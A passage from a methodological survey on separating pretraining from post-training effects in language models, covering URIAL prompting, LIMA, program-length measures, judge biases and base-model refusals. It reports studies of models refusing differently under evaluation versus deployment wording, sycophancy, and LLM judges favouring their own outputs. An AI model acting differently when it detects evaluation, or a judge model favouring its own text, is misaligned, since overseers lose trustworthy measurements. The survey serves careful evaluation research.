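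The size of the remaining gap also depends on how much post-training the assistant received. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, ran Lin and colleagues' test on two newer model families. Not counting safety, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 after tuning, while EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, averaged 4.27 with URIAL and 4.29 after tuning. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the difference may come from preference optimization, which the Llama assistant had received and the EuroLLM assistant had not. If so, EuroLLM's near tie would show only that a prompt can replace a light form of tuning, not post-training in general.

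The prompt worked less well with smaller models. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after tuning. A small base model may lack the knowledge, or it may be worse at learning from examples, and we can't tell which from a low score alone.

When a prompted base model shows a behavior, information in the prompt may be partly responsible, and how much this matters depends on the behavior. With URIAL, Mistral-7B's base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its name to Meta, while the assistant answered that it hadn't changed its name. The prompt doesn't mention Facebook, so the fact must have come from pretraining. The prompt matters more for refusal. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, but its prompt includes a refusal and a written rule that permits refusing. The higher score therefore shows that the base model can imitate a cautious assistant when given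 a description and an example of one, but not that pretraining made the model cautious.

For the same reason, URIAL would be a poor choice for testing sycophancy. Lin and colleagues deliberately wrote example answers that begin by affirming the user's query, so a model's agreement with a user's opinion could come from the examples. Zhao and colleagues found that the answers matter more than the questions. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 with the three answers alone, almost the same as its 6.99 with the full set. When each answer followed the wrong question, it scored 5.04, lower than its 6.52 with no examples.

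The information in the prompt also often comes from other models' post-training. Lin and colleagues modeled the style of their answers on ChatGPT's. The published SkillMix samples list GPT-4-Turbo as their author, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen used GPT-4 to write the examples they added to URIAL. A base model that imitates such answers is copying habits that another company's post-training produced. Its pretraining data may also have included such text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have been trained on the output of other language models.

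### Both models, with and without the prompt

URIAL studies usually compare a base model that has the prompt with an assistant that doesn't. This comparison answers a practical question, whether prompting can replace tuning, but it changes two things at once. A fuller control runs both models with and without the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B-v0.2 include all four combinations. These are the scores on the first MT-Bench question:

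| | Without URIAL | With URIAL | Effect of URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.52 | 6.99 | +0.47 |
| Assistant | 7.92 | 7.58 | −0.34 |
| Effect of post-training | +1.40 | +0.59 | |

The usual comparison puts the assistant 0.93 points ahead (7.92 − 6.99). The effect of post-training is 1.40 without URIAL and 0.59 with it. The difference, −0.81, is the interaction between post-training and the prompt. A little over half of it comes from URIAL raising the base model's score, and the rest from URIAL lowering the assistant's. Reporting only the 0.59 would understate what post-training contributes, even though both models received the same prompt. The four scores come from separate experiments, but repeated runs of the assistant varied by less than 0.1, so the broad pattern is probably real.

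URIAL lowered both models' scores on follow-up questions, from 5.68 to 5.55 for the base model and from 7.18 to 6.48 for the assistant. It therefore does not work as a matched prompt for conversations, although it is reasonable for single questions.

Later studies have used prompted base models as controls in other ways. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) gives base models a few examples of each task but considers a direct comparison of scores unfair, because a tuned model has seen far more task data. It therefore mainly measures how closely the two models' scores correlate. This avoids penalizing the base model for a weaker prompt, but two unrelated models would also show some correlation because some tasks are harder than others.

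*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used the Olmo 3 7B base model as a control for a finding about refusals. It presented the same requests as part of a safety evaluation, as part of normal deployment, or with neutral wording. The base model's refusal rate was 10.7 percentage points lower under the evaluation wording than under the deployment wording, while Olmo 3 Instruct refused more often under the evaluation wording. Post-training raised the refusal rate by 33.6 points under the evaluation wording and by 18.6 under the deployment wording. Testing only Olmo 3 Instruct would not have shown that the difference had reversed direction.

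The prompts, decoding settings and judge were the same for both models, but the base model's replies averaged 433 tokens and the assistant's 31. A "refusal" within a long continuation may not mean the same thing as an assistant's one-line refusal. Giving both models worked examples with short answers would make their outputs more comparable, provided the examples neither showed nor discouraged refusing.

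## Changing the amount and kind of tuning data

Experimenters can prompt a base model to see what it does with its weights unchanged. They can also tune it on very little data, or on data that leaves something out, such as the instructions. If the behavior still appears, whatever they left out can't be its source, and pretraining becomes a more likely one.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its abilities "almost entirely during pretraining". They reasoned that a rather small set of examples should then be enough to tune it. To test this, they tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with replies, using SFT alone, with no preference data or RL.

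The team selected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and sampled 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's reply equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's reply was rated equal or better in 46% of cases against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003.

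Those assistants also had different base models, so the percentages reflect differences in both pretraining and tuning. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing LIMA with Alpaca 65B, which they made by tuning LIMA's base model on 52,000 examples from an earlier project. People tended to prefer LIMA's replies, although Alpaca was tuned on 52 times as many examples.

To find out which properties of the data mattered, the team tuned a 7B model on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its replies from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by about 0.5 points. Training on varied questions from Stack Exchange led to higher grades than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, but the two sites also differ in other ways. The grade did not visibly change as the team increased the number of filtered examples up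 to 16-fold.

LIMA's 1,000 tuning examples each contain only one reply, yet the tuned model could hold a conversation of several turns, failing in 15 of 42 turns. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues and tuned the base model again, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They concluded that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and that a little supervision had brought out the ability.

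### What few examples can add

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a little tuning data will be enough, but a little data could also be enough for other reasons, for example because the examples supply what the model lacked. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff. The base model correctly answered 8 of 100 direct questions about them. After tuning on those questions and their answers, it correctly answered 65. This is memorization, since the test repeated the training questions, but the model did acquire new facts from 100 examples. It also correctly answered 37 questions that required a further step of reasoning, up from 12.

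A dataset with few examples can also be a large intervention. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, and the released model had gone through them between five and ten times. Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoint by hand, using another 50 prompts. They took highly rated Stack Exchange questions and the top answer to each, then removed answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. Each remaining example therefore reflects many readers' votes as well as the researchers' idea of how an assistant should write. Choosing 1,000 examples from a much larger pool gives the model information about what people want, and the example count doesn't measure that information.

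The content of the examples can matter more than their number. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and, separately, on 1,000 school-level math problems from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the math version solved 46.5%. Some of this gap may come from answer formatting, which the math examples also teach. Yet when a language model judged both versions' replies to the math questions, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time. LIMA's own evaluations relied on preferences and helpfulness grades, so they could easily have missed such a difference.

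### How scores grow with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues read the hypothesis as predicting that a few examples will bring a model to its best performance on a task. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples of math, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. In each case they fitted a curve of the form

P = a · D^(1/b)

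where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for one model and task. For Llama-3-8B on math, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. In coding, the same model has b = 23.43, and ten times the data raises the score by only about 10%. These are the values of the fitted curves for GSM8K:

| Base model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
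|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.6% | 32.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.8% | 14.9% | 21.5% |

The scores rise throughout this range, unlike the helpfulness grades in the LIMA experiment. The formula describes the range the team tested, but it can't hold everywhere because it gives a score of zero for no examples and eventually exceeds 100%. The test set might have leaked into the pretraining data, so the team repeated the math test on newly written problems and found a similar trend.

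They also used GPT-4o to classify the wrong answers by error type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities do not come entirely from pretraining, because it can improve its reasoning, or learn to apply it, during post-training.

Attribution depends on whether tuning added an ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 30 of 100 attempts, and in 60 of 100 after tuning. The tuning may have taught it a new method, or made it use a method it already had more consistently. A score based on one attempt per problem rises in either case. The number of tuning examples doesn't show which happened, because thousands may only make a latent ability reliable, while a hundred can add something new. Distinguishing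 the two requires many samples from the base model.

The table's columns also give evidence of pretraining's influence. With the same 1,000 math examples, Llama-3-8B scores about 33 points higher than Llama-2-7B. This is a pretraining effect as defined earlier, although the two base models differ in size and design as well as in corpus. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the better base model stayed ahead at every amount of tuning data. LIMA's main experiment used only one base model, so it could not measure this effect.

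In a further condition of the experiment with news events, the team put a description of the event in the prompt. The base model still answered only 49 of the direct questions and 34 of the harder ones. A version tuned on questions with several steps answered 86 and 71. A version tuned instead on LIMA's general examples answered 58 and 48, which closes more than a third of the gap on the harder questions without any special training in reasoning. At least part of the base model's deficit was therefore probably a failure to treat the prompt as a question to answer, rather than a lack of ability.

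### Tuning without instructions, or on one task

Reducing the number of examples doesn't show what the remaining ones taught. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead removed the instructions. They tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an early Ai2 model, on only the replies from LIMA, so the models learned what good replies look like without seeing which instruction each one answered. They then used a language model to judge these models against versions tuned on the full instruction-reply pairs. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

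The Llama-2 model tuned on replies alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, while its untuned base model won 2.4%. The OLMo model tuned the same way won 43.7%, while its base model won 4.7%. The tuned models must have learned how to match replies to instructions in pretraining, the only other stage they had. Slightly under 10% of the replies restated their instructions, which could have given the instructions away during tuning, but the OLMo model still won 43.3% with this restating approximately removed. The chat layout's "user" and "assistant" labels might also have helped, but replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama-2's win rate by only 1.5 points.

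Hewitt and colleagues also gave each base model an instruction and compared the probability of the reply that matched it with that of a good reply to a different instruction. The Llama-2-7B base model assigned the matching reply a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model therefore already usually favored the matching reply over one written for another instruction. It failed to generate such replies because other continuations were more probable than any of them.

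This explanation suggests that tuning has to teach the model what good replies look like. To check, the team tuned the models on a single narrow task, with 374 to 1,000 examples, and gave them general instructions. These are the win rates against the model tuned on LIMA's full pairs:

| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
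| School-level math | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model tuned on poems answered a question about how the US states got their names in prose, discussing geography and early settlers. Models tuned on math also gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but usually ended them with four hash signs and a number, as the math solutions did. The chess model replied to almost everything with a chess game, so not every kind of tuning brings out instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the model produced chess openings too readily because they vary little.

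They then replaced tuning with three handwritten rules that adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the reply, penalize words already used in it, and change the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after its best single-task tuning. The team chose the rules and their weights by trial on a separate set of instructions, so the rules contain some information about what people want. However, they cannot encode how to write a recipe.

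One of the fixed tokens is the left angle bracket, which the base model tended to copy from the chat layout. Others, such as "I" and "should", are words it often used to begin a mistaken refusal. This suggests that the base model's 2.4% is partly due to an unsuitable prompt, and that the effect of tuning would look smaller if the base model were given a prompt like URIAL.

The conclusion about pretraining also depends on what the corpus contained. If Llama-2's developers had included instructions with replies, the result would show only that some instruction tuning had already happened during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally put such data in the corpus, and found similar results.

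### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to restrict post-training is to limit which part of the network it can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* by Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), the part is the output layer. A language model first turns the text so far into a vector h. The output layer then multiplies h by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything that computes h in the base versions of Llama-2 and trained only an addition to W. The training brought the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama-2-chat on the same text. They call what this small change can carry "superficial knowledge". These are the results on GSM8K, on a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and on TruthfulQA, which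 tests for common misconceptions:

| Model | GSM8K, correct | AdvBench, harmful replies | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new layer removed all the harmful replies but recovered only 53% and 62% of the gain in math. In one example, both the chat model and the modified base model calculated that three orders of pastries cost $204, $160 and $330. The chat model correctly added these to get $694, but the modified model wrote $894. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety is largely superficial in their sense, while math also requires changes deeper in the network.

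However, a change can be shallow in the network and still come from post-training. The new output layer learned when to refuse by imitating Llama-2-chat, so its refusals come from Meta's post-training. The experiment does show that the base model's vector h contains enough information to trigger refusals on these requests. As with URIAL's refusals, this doesn't show that pretraining made the model cautious, and the base model's 66% rate of harmful replies suggests that it didn't.

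In the same experiment, a 7B model's rate of harmful replies rose to 84% after tuning on LIMA's data. In the original study, the much larger LIMA model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, after training on data with only 13 examples of declining a request. The two tests differ too much to compare directly. But general examples that make a model more willing to follow instructions can also make it more willing to follow harmful ones, so its behavior after tuning on a small dataset doesn't simply reflect a fixed character from pretraining.

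### Counting bits instead of examples

These studies measure the size of an intervention in different units: examples, rules or layers. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all of them into the length of a computer program. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

- C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T
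- C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can use a model with weights θ

The difference between C(T, δ) and C(T, δ | θ) is the information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many tasks with a high C(T, δ), a pretrained model makes C(T, δ | θ) small. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly, and C(T, δ) is hard even to estimate, because that would require the shortest program that solves, for example, math problems without any language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore estimate only C(T, δ | θ). The length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist.

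Their programs are Python scripts that contain a prompt, some tuning examples or a set of extra weights. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length. The model itself compresses the prompts and examples, so a token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token at 50% probability takes 1 bit, and one at 1% takes about 6.6 bits. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the length. This fits the definition, since only information that the model lacks should count.

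In one result, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, roughly a short paragraph of plain text) brings the 32B Olmo 3 model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without help, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, 654 bits (about 82 bytes) remain for the compressed prompt. A method for solving math word problems would hardly fit in 82 bytes, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the base model. The number of examples in LIMA could not support this inference, because it puts no comparable limit on what the examples contain.

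The result depends heavily on the target score. The same model reaches 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and gaining the last six points takes roughly 275 times as many bits as that entire program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, arguing that a task can need little information to reach a good score and far more to reach the best one. They also object to defining superficial knowledge by the output layer. On GSM8K, retraining that layer in the 7B Olmo 3 model produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives.

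Program length is better suited to studying skills than behavioral tendencies. A program that refuses every request needs only a few bytes and no model, so finding a short one provides no evidence about pretraining. A one-sentence prompt might get a base model to agree with the user, and another might get it to disagree, so program length doesn't show which the model tends to do.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages. With the 7B Olmo 3 model, their best GSM8K score was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from pretrained weights. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). With the post-trained model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it accessible with far less information.

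For a smaller model, SmolLM3, the pretrained version reached its best score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. The model itself is about that size, with 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, so the program contained a complete new set of weights. This bound is too loose to show much about what the model had learned in pretraining. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, the post-training of both models also included training data for GSM8K, so the post-trained models had already received some of the information that the programs would otherwise have had to supply. They also count only the first stage of training as pretraining, so their comparison of pretrained and post-trained models includes the effect of midtraining, which was large for Olmo 3's math scores.

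## Judges and filters that score the outputs

Much of the evidence on how much post-training adds, including the ratings of URIAL and LIMA, comes from judges, meaning people or language models that score free-form replies. If the layout of a reply affects a judge's scores, a difference in layout between a base model and the assistant trained from it will look like a difference in the ability or values that the experimenter wants to measure.

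A judge can score one reply at a time (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise) (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, 2026). In AlpacaEval, a widely used pairwise test, the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, reply to the same 805 instructions. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of replies in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's reply is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself gets 50%.

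A judge may give a base model a low score for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. The model may answer correctly and then run on into another question, or put the right answer in the middle of an invented forum thread, and the judge may mark the reply down for the extra text. This probably helps explain why Hewitt and colleagues' handwritten rules, one of which ends replies sooner, raised a base model's win rate so much.

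### Length and style

Judges also tend to prefer longer replies. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared those answers with its own standard replies. Its win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. The model's weights were the same throughout, so changing a one-sentence instruction moved the score by 41 points.

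To correct for length, the team fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it has the form

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the replies, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. The third term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the second term to zero, as if the replies were equally long, gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose the first and third terms add to −0.5 and the length term is +0.8. The model's win rate would be 57% before the length correction and 38% after it.

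With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4, whose replies were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

That validation used chatbots, and the method is harder to apply to a base model. When a base model's reply is long, it has often run on into a new question, and setting the length difference to zero doesn't remove that question. It would be better to cut the reply where the answer ends before judging it. Length may also be part of the behavior the experimenter wants to attribute. If post-training makes a model write longer replies and users find them more helpful, controlling for length removes a real effect of post-training.

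Length is only one feature of style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned base models on conversations that users had had with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best tuned model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The team also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

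| Model | Base | Tuned on ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on ChatGPT-written factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the conversations made the models write like ChatGPT but didn't improve their factual accuracy. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned version 81%, and a second ChatGPT reply 83%, so the tuned model's imitation of this habit was nearly complete. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

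An experimenter would conclude from the ratings alone that a little post-training can nearly turn a base model into ChatGPT, and from the factual scores alone that it does harm. The factual scores also have a format problem. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a chatty answer may be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a conflict between conversational training and the test format caused some of the decline. The tuned models also became much better at following instructions, which the factual test doesn't measure.

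More recent judges can still reward length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges kept giving long medical answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

### Judges that favor their own outputs

A language model used as a judge may also favor its own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those of others. All three showed some preference for their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing better increased their preference for it roughly in proportion.

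Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the judge's preference in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. They averaged the two orders to correct for this, but Llama 2's verdicts still provide little information about the summaries.

Some apparent self-preference is also uncertainty about which reply is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge chose its own reply when it was the worse of two, then repeated the test with an equally poor reply from another model in its place. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. On AlpacaEval questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior replies an average probability of 39.1%, but the difference was only 6.8 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 models, the difference was about zero or negative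 up to 3 billion parameters, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The small judges mostly couldn't tell which reply was better, while the larger ones had a real but modest bias.

Ansari and colleagues tested eight newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 medical questions and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. For every answer, the team subtracted the rank its own author gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. Naming the authors reduced the bias by only about 0.09 positions, so hiding the names is not enough to prevent it. The comparison holds the quality of each answer constant, but it can't separate a preference for familiar style from agreement with the answer's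 content, since a model that gets a drug dose wrong when answering will tend to make the same mistake when judging.

Self-preference bias also differs between judges and tests. With another measure, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found almost no bias in DeepSeek-V3 (0.024) and a bias against its own outputs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.229). A judge's record on one task is therefore weak evidence of whether it is neutral on another.

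All eight models in Ansari and colleagues' study were assistants, so their result doesn't directly measure how judges score base models. But it suggests that a judge could bias a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. Post-training data often contains replies written by other companies' models, as Olmo 3's does. If the judge is related to one of those models, it may score the post-trained model higher for a style that the base model never learned, and the experimenter would mistake this for an improvement in quality.

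### Dropping incoherent replies

Many experimenters remove incoherent replies before scoring the rest. This avoids penalizing the base model for gibberish, but it introduces another bias. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 replies, a filter drops 500, and 300 of the remaining 500 show the behavior. The reported rate is 60%, but the rate over all 1,000 replies could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the dropped replies show the behavior, to 80%, if all of them do. In general, if the filter keeps a share k of the replies and the rate among these is r, the overall rate lies between kr and kr + (1 − k).

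The filter usually removes far fewer of the assistant's replies, so even the direction of the post-training effect can be uncertain. Suppose the assistant keeps 98% of its replies and shows the behavior in 70% of those. Its overall rate must then lie between 68.6% and 70.6%. The filtered rates suggest that post-training raised the behavior's rate by 10 points, but the full data is consistent with anything from an 11-point fall to a 41-point rise.

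In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked three base models and their post-trained versions for personal advice. GPT-4o marked whether each reply emotionally validated the user, and GPT-4o-mini filtered for replies that were both coherent and responsive to the user's situation. Across the advice tests, the filter kept only 15–48% of the base models' replies, but over 90% of replies from most post-trained checkpoints. For the Olmo 3 base model, filtering kept 36% of replies on one set of questions and raised the validation rate from 26.4% to 47.1%.

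The team also scored the replies before filtering, and those scores imply that about 15% of the dropped replies counted as validating. Neither the lower rate before filtering nor the higher rate after it is obviously the right one. The lower rate includes text that could hardly validate anyone, such as loops of repeated words. The higher rate comes from replies selected for addressing the user's situation, which may make validation more likely. The surviving replies may also come from easier or more familiar questions, so the filter can change the mix of questions as well as the quality of the text. Comparing the two models only on questions where both replies survived would at least keep the questions the same.

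Small details of a filter can matter too. In another of their tests, Yang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Question:" that suggest the model has invented a new question. They say they removed these outputs, but their published code cuts the reply at the phrase and keeps what comes before it. Cutting is better because it preserves any answer the model had already given. But the list of phrases also includes "Patient:" and "Doctor:", which could appear in a legitimate answer to one of the test's medical questions.

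The same test measured whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Off-topic replies to the objection stayed in the total but never counted as abandoning the answer. The test therefore scored incoherent replies as resistance, which would lower a base model's sycophancy rate.

Retrying until a reply has the right format also filters the outputs, but less visibly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), each model answered every question five times, and the judge received only the first correctly formatted answer. If a base model gets the format right in 20% of attempts, it will have at least one usable answer to about 67% of questions. Reporting only that a third of the questions had no usable answer would hide the fact that 80% of attempts had the wrong format.

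### What each remedy costs

Experimenters can avoid using a judge by offering fixed answer options and reading their probabilities from the model. Yao and colleagues did this in their study of sycophancy, partly because judging free text would add a second model's behavior to the measurement. But they calculated the probabilities over the option letters alone, which can act as a hidden filter by excluding text that isn't an answer. If a model gives A a probability of 3%, B 1%, and text that isn't an answer 96%, the rescaled probability of A is 75%. Experimenters can guard against this by also reporting the total probability of the options before rescaling, or by letting the model continue writing, as Yao and colleagues did.

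Fixed options can also measure a preference for a label. Yang and colleagues showed models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the posters to be at fault, and the models had to reply with one of two labels. The Olmo 3 base model sided with the poster in 99.7% of cases and the SmolLM3 base model in 0.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each model choosing nearly the same label whatever the post said. Taken at face value, the scores would suggest that one base model is extremely sycophantic and the other not at all. With lettered options, experimenters can vary the order, as Yao and colleagues did, so that the correct answer falls equally often on each letter. This keeps a preference for one letter from being mistaken for knowledge, but it doesn't ensure that the model's answer depends on the question.

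If the behavior only exists in free text, rewriting every reply in one style can hide which model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues repeated an experiment by Mahbub and Feng that used synonyms and paraphrases to reduce self-preference on reading questions. Under the stricter comparison, two of the three judges listed for this test showed no preference for their own answers and the third showed a preference of 6.5 points, so for most of them paraphrasing would have had little self-preference to remove. With base models, the rewriting model may also repair a confused answer or delete a flattering phrase that was part of the behavior under study.

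Blind human scoring avoids a language model's preference for its own text, but it is slow and expensive, and people respond to style too. Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert raters and harder prompts. They excluded coding and non-English prompts because their crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so the choice of raters limited which behaviors they could test. Raters may also recognize the type of model even when its name is hidden, since a reply that drifts into an invented quiz is easy to identify as a base model's.

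With little extra work, researchers can report how many replies were excluded and the lowest and highest rates possible depending on how those replies would have been scored. For Olmo 3's filtered validation rate, the range would be about 17% to 81%. This is too wide to be of much use alone, but it shows how strongly the reported 47.1% depends on the filter. Scoring the excluded replies separately narrows the range, where a judge can score them sensibly.

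Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families. This reduces the influence of any one model's preference for its own text, but it requires more judging. It doesn't remove biases that all the judges share, which may well include a preference for replies written like an assistant's. Human-written replies are a useful check because they can be coherent without sounding like an assistant. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score human and model replies to the same advice questions. It marked 19.3% of the human replies as validating, compared with 88.7% of those from the released Olmo 3 assistant.

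## Refusal and the transfer of internal directions

Refusal of harmful requests used to look like it came entirely from post-training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, wrote that base models do not refuse such requests and that developers train assistants to refuse them. Researchers have since counted refusals in base models and compared activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, between base and post-trained models. Activations can carry information that a base model doesn't express in a readable reply, but it is harder to tell what they mean for behavior.

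### Refusals before post-training

In 2024, four interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (whose chat version is Vicuna). They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

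These rates depend on the prompt. Qwen's base model could use its chat template, but Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its own, so the researchers changed the template's label for the model's turn to "assistant". As in the sycophancy tests, this label is itself a cue, and one reader pointed out that a base model would probably refuse less often if the label were "henchman". For LLaMA 1, the researchers removed Vicuna's system prompt because its description of a helpful and polite assistant might have caused the refusals.

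Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were released after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their pretraining data may contain ChatGPT's refusals. LLaMA 1 serves as a control because its web data is older. Its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, though in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna gave long, moralizing explanations. Pythia 12B, another model with older data, refused 13% when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the researchers added Vicuna's system prompt.

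Base models can therefore produce refusals without having been trained on ChatGPT's. But the control doesn't show how much ChatGPT's text contributed to the newer models' refusals, and LLaMA 1 is also less capable than Gemma 2. Many of the refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia were "incompetent refusals", replies that the model doesn't understand or doesn't know how to help. Such replies are common on the internet, and counting opening phrases can't distinguish them from objections to harm. Pythia's 100% refusal rate is especially hard to interpret without its rate for harmless requests under the same system prompt.

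### How researchers find and compare directions

At each layer of the network, and at each token of the prompt, the activations form a vector of several thousand numbers. To find a direction for refusal, experimenters run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

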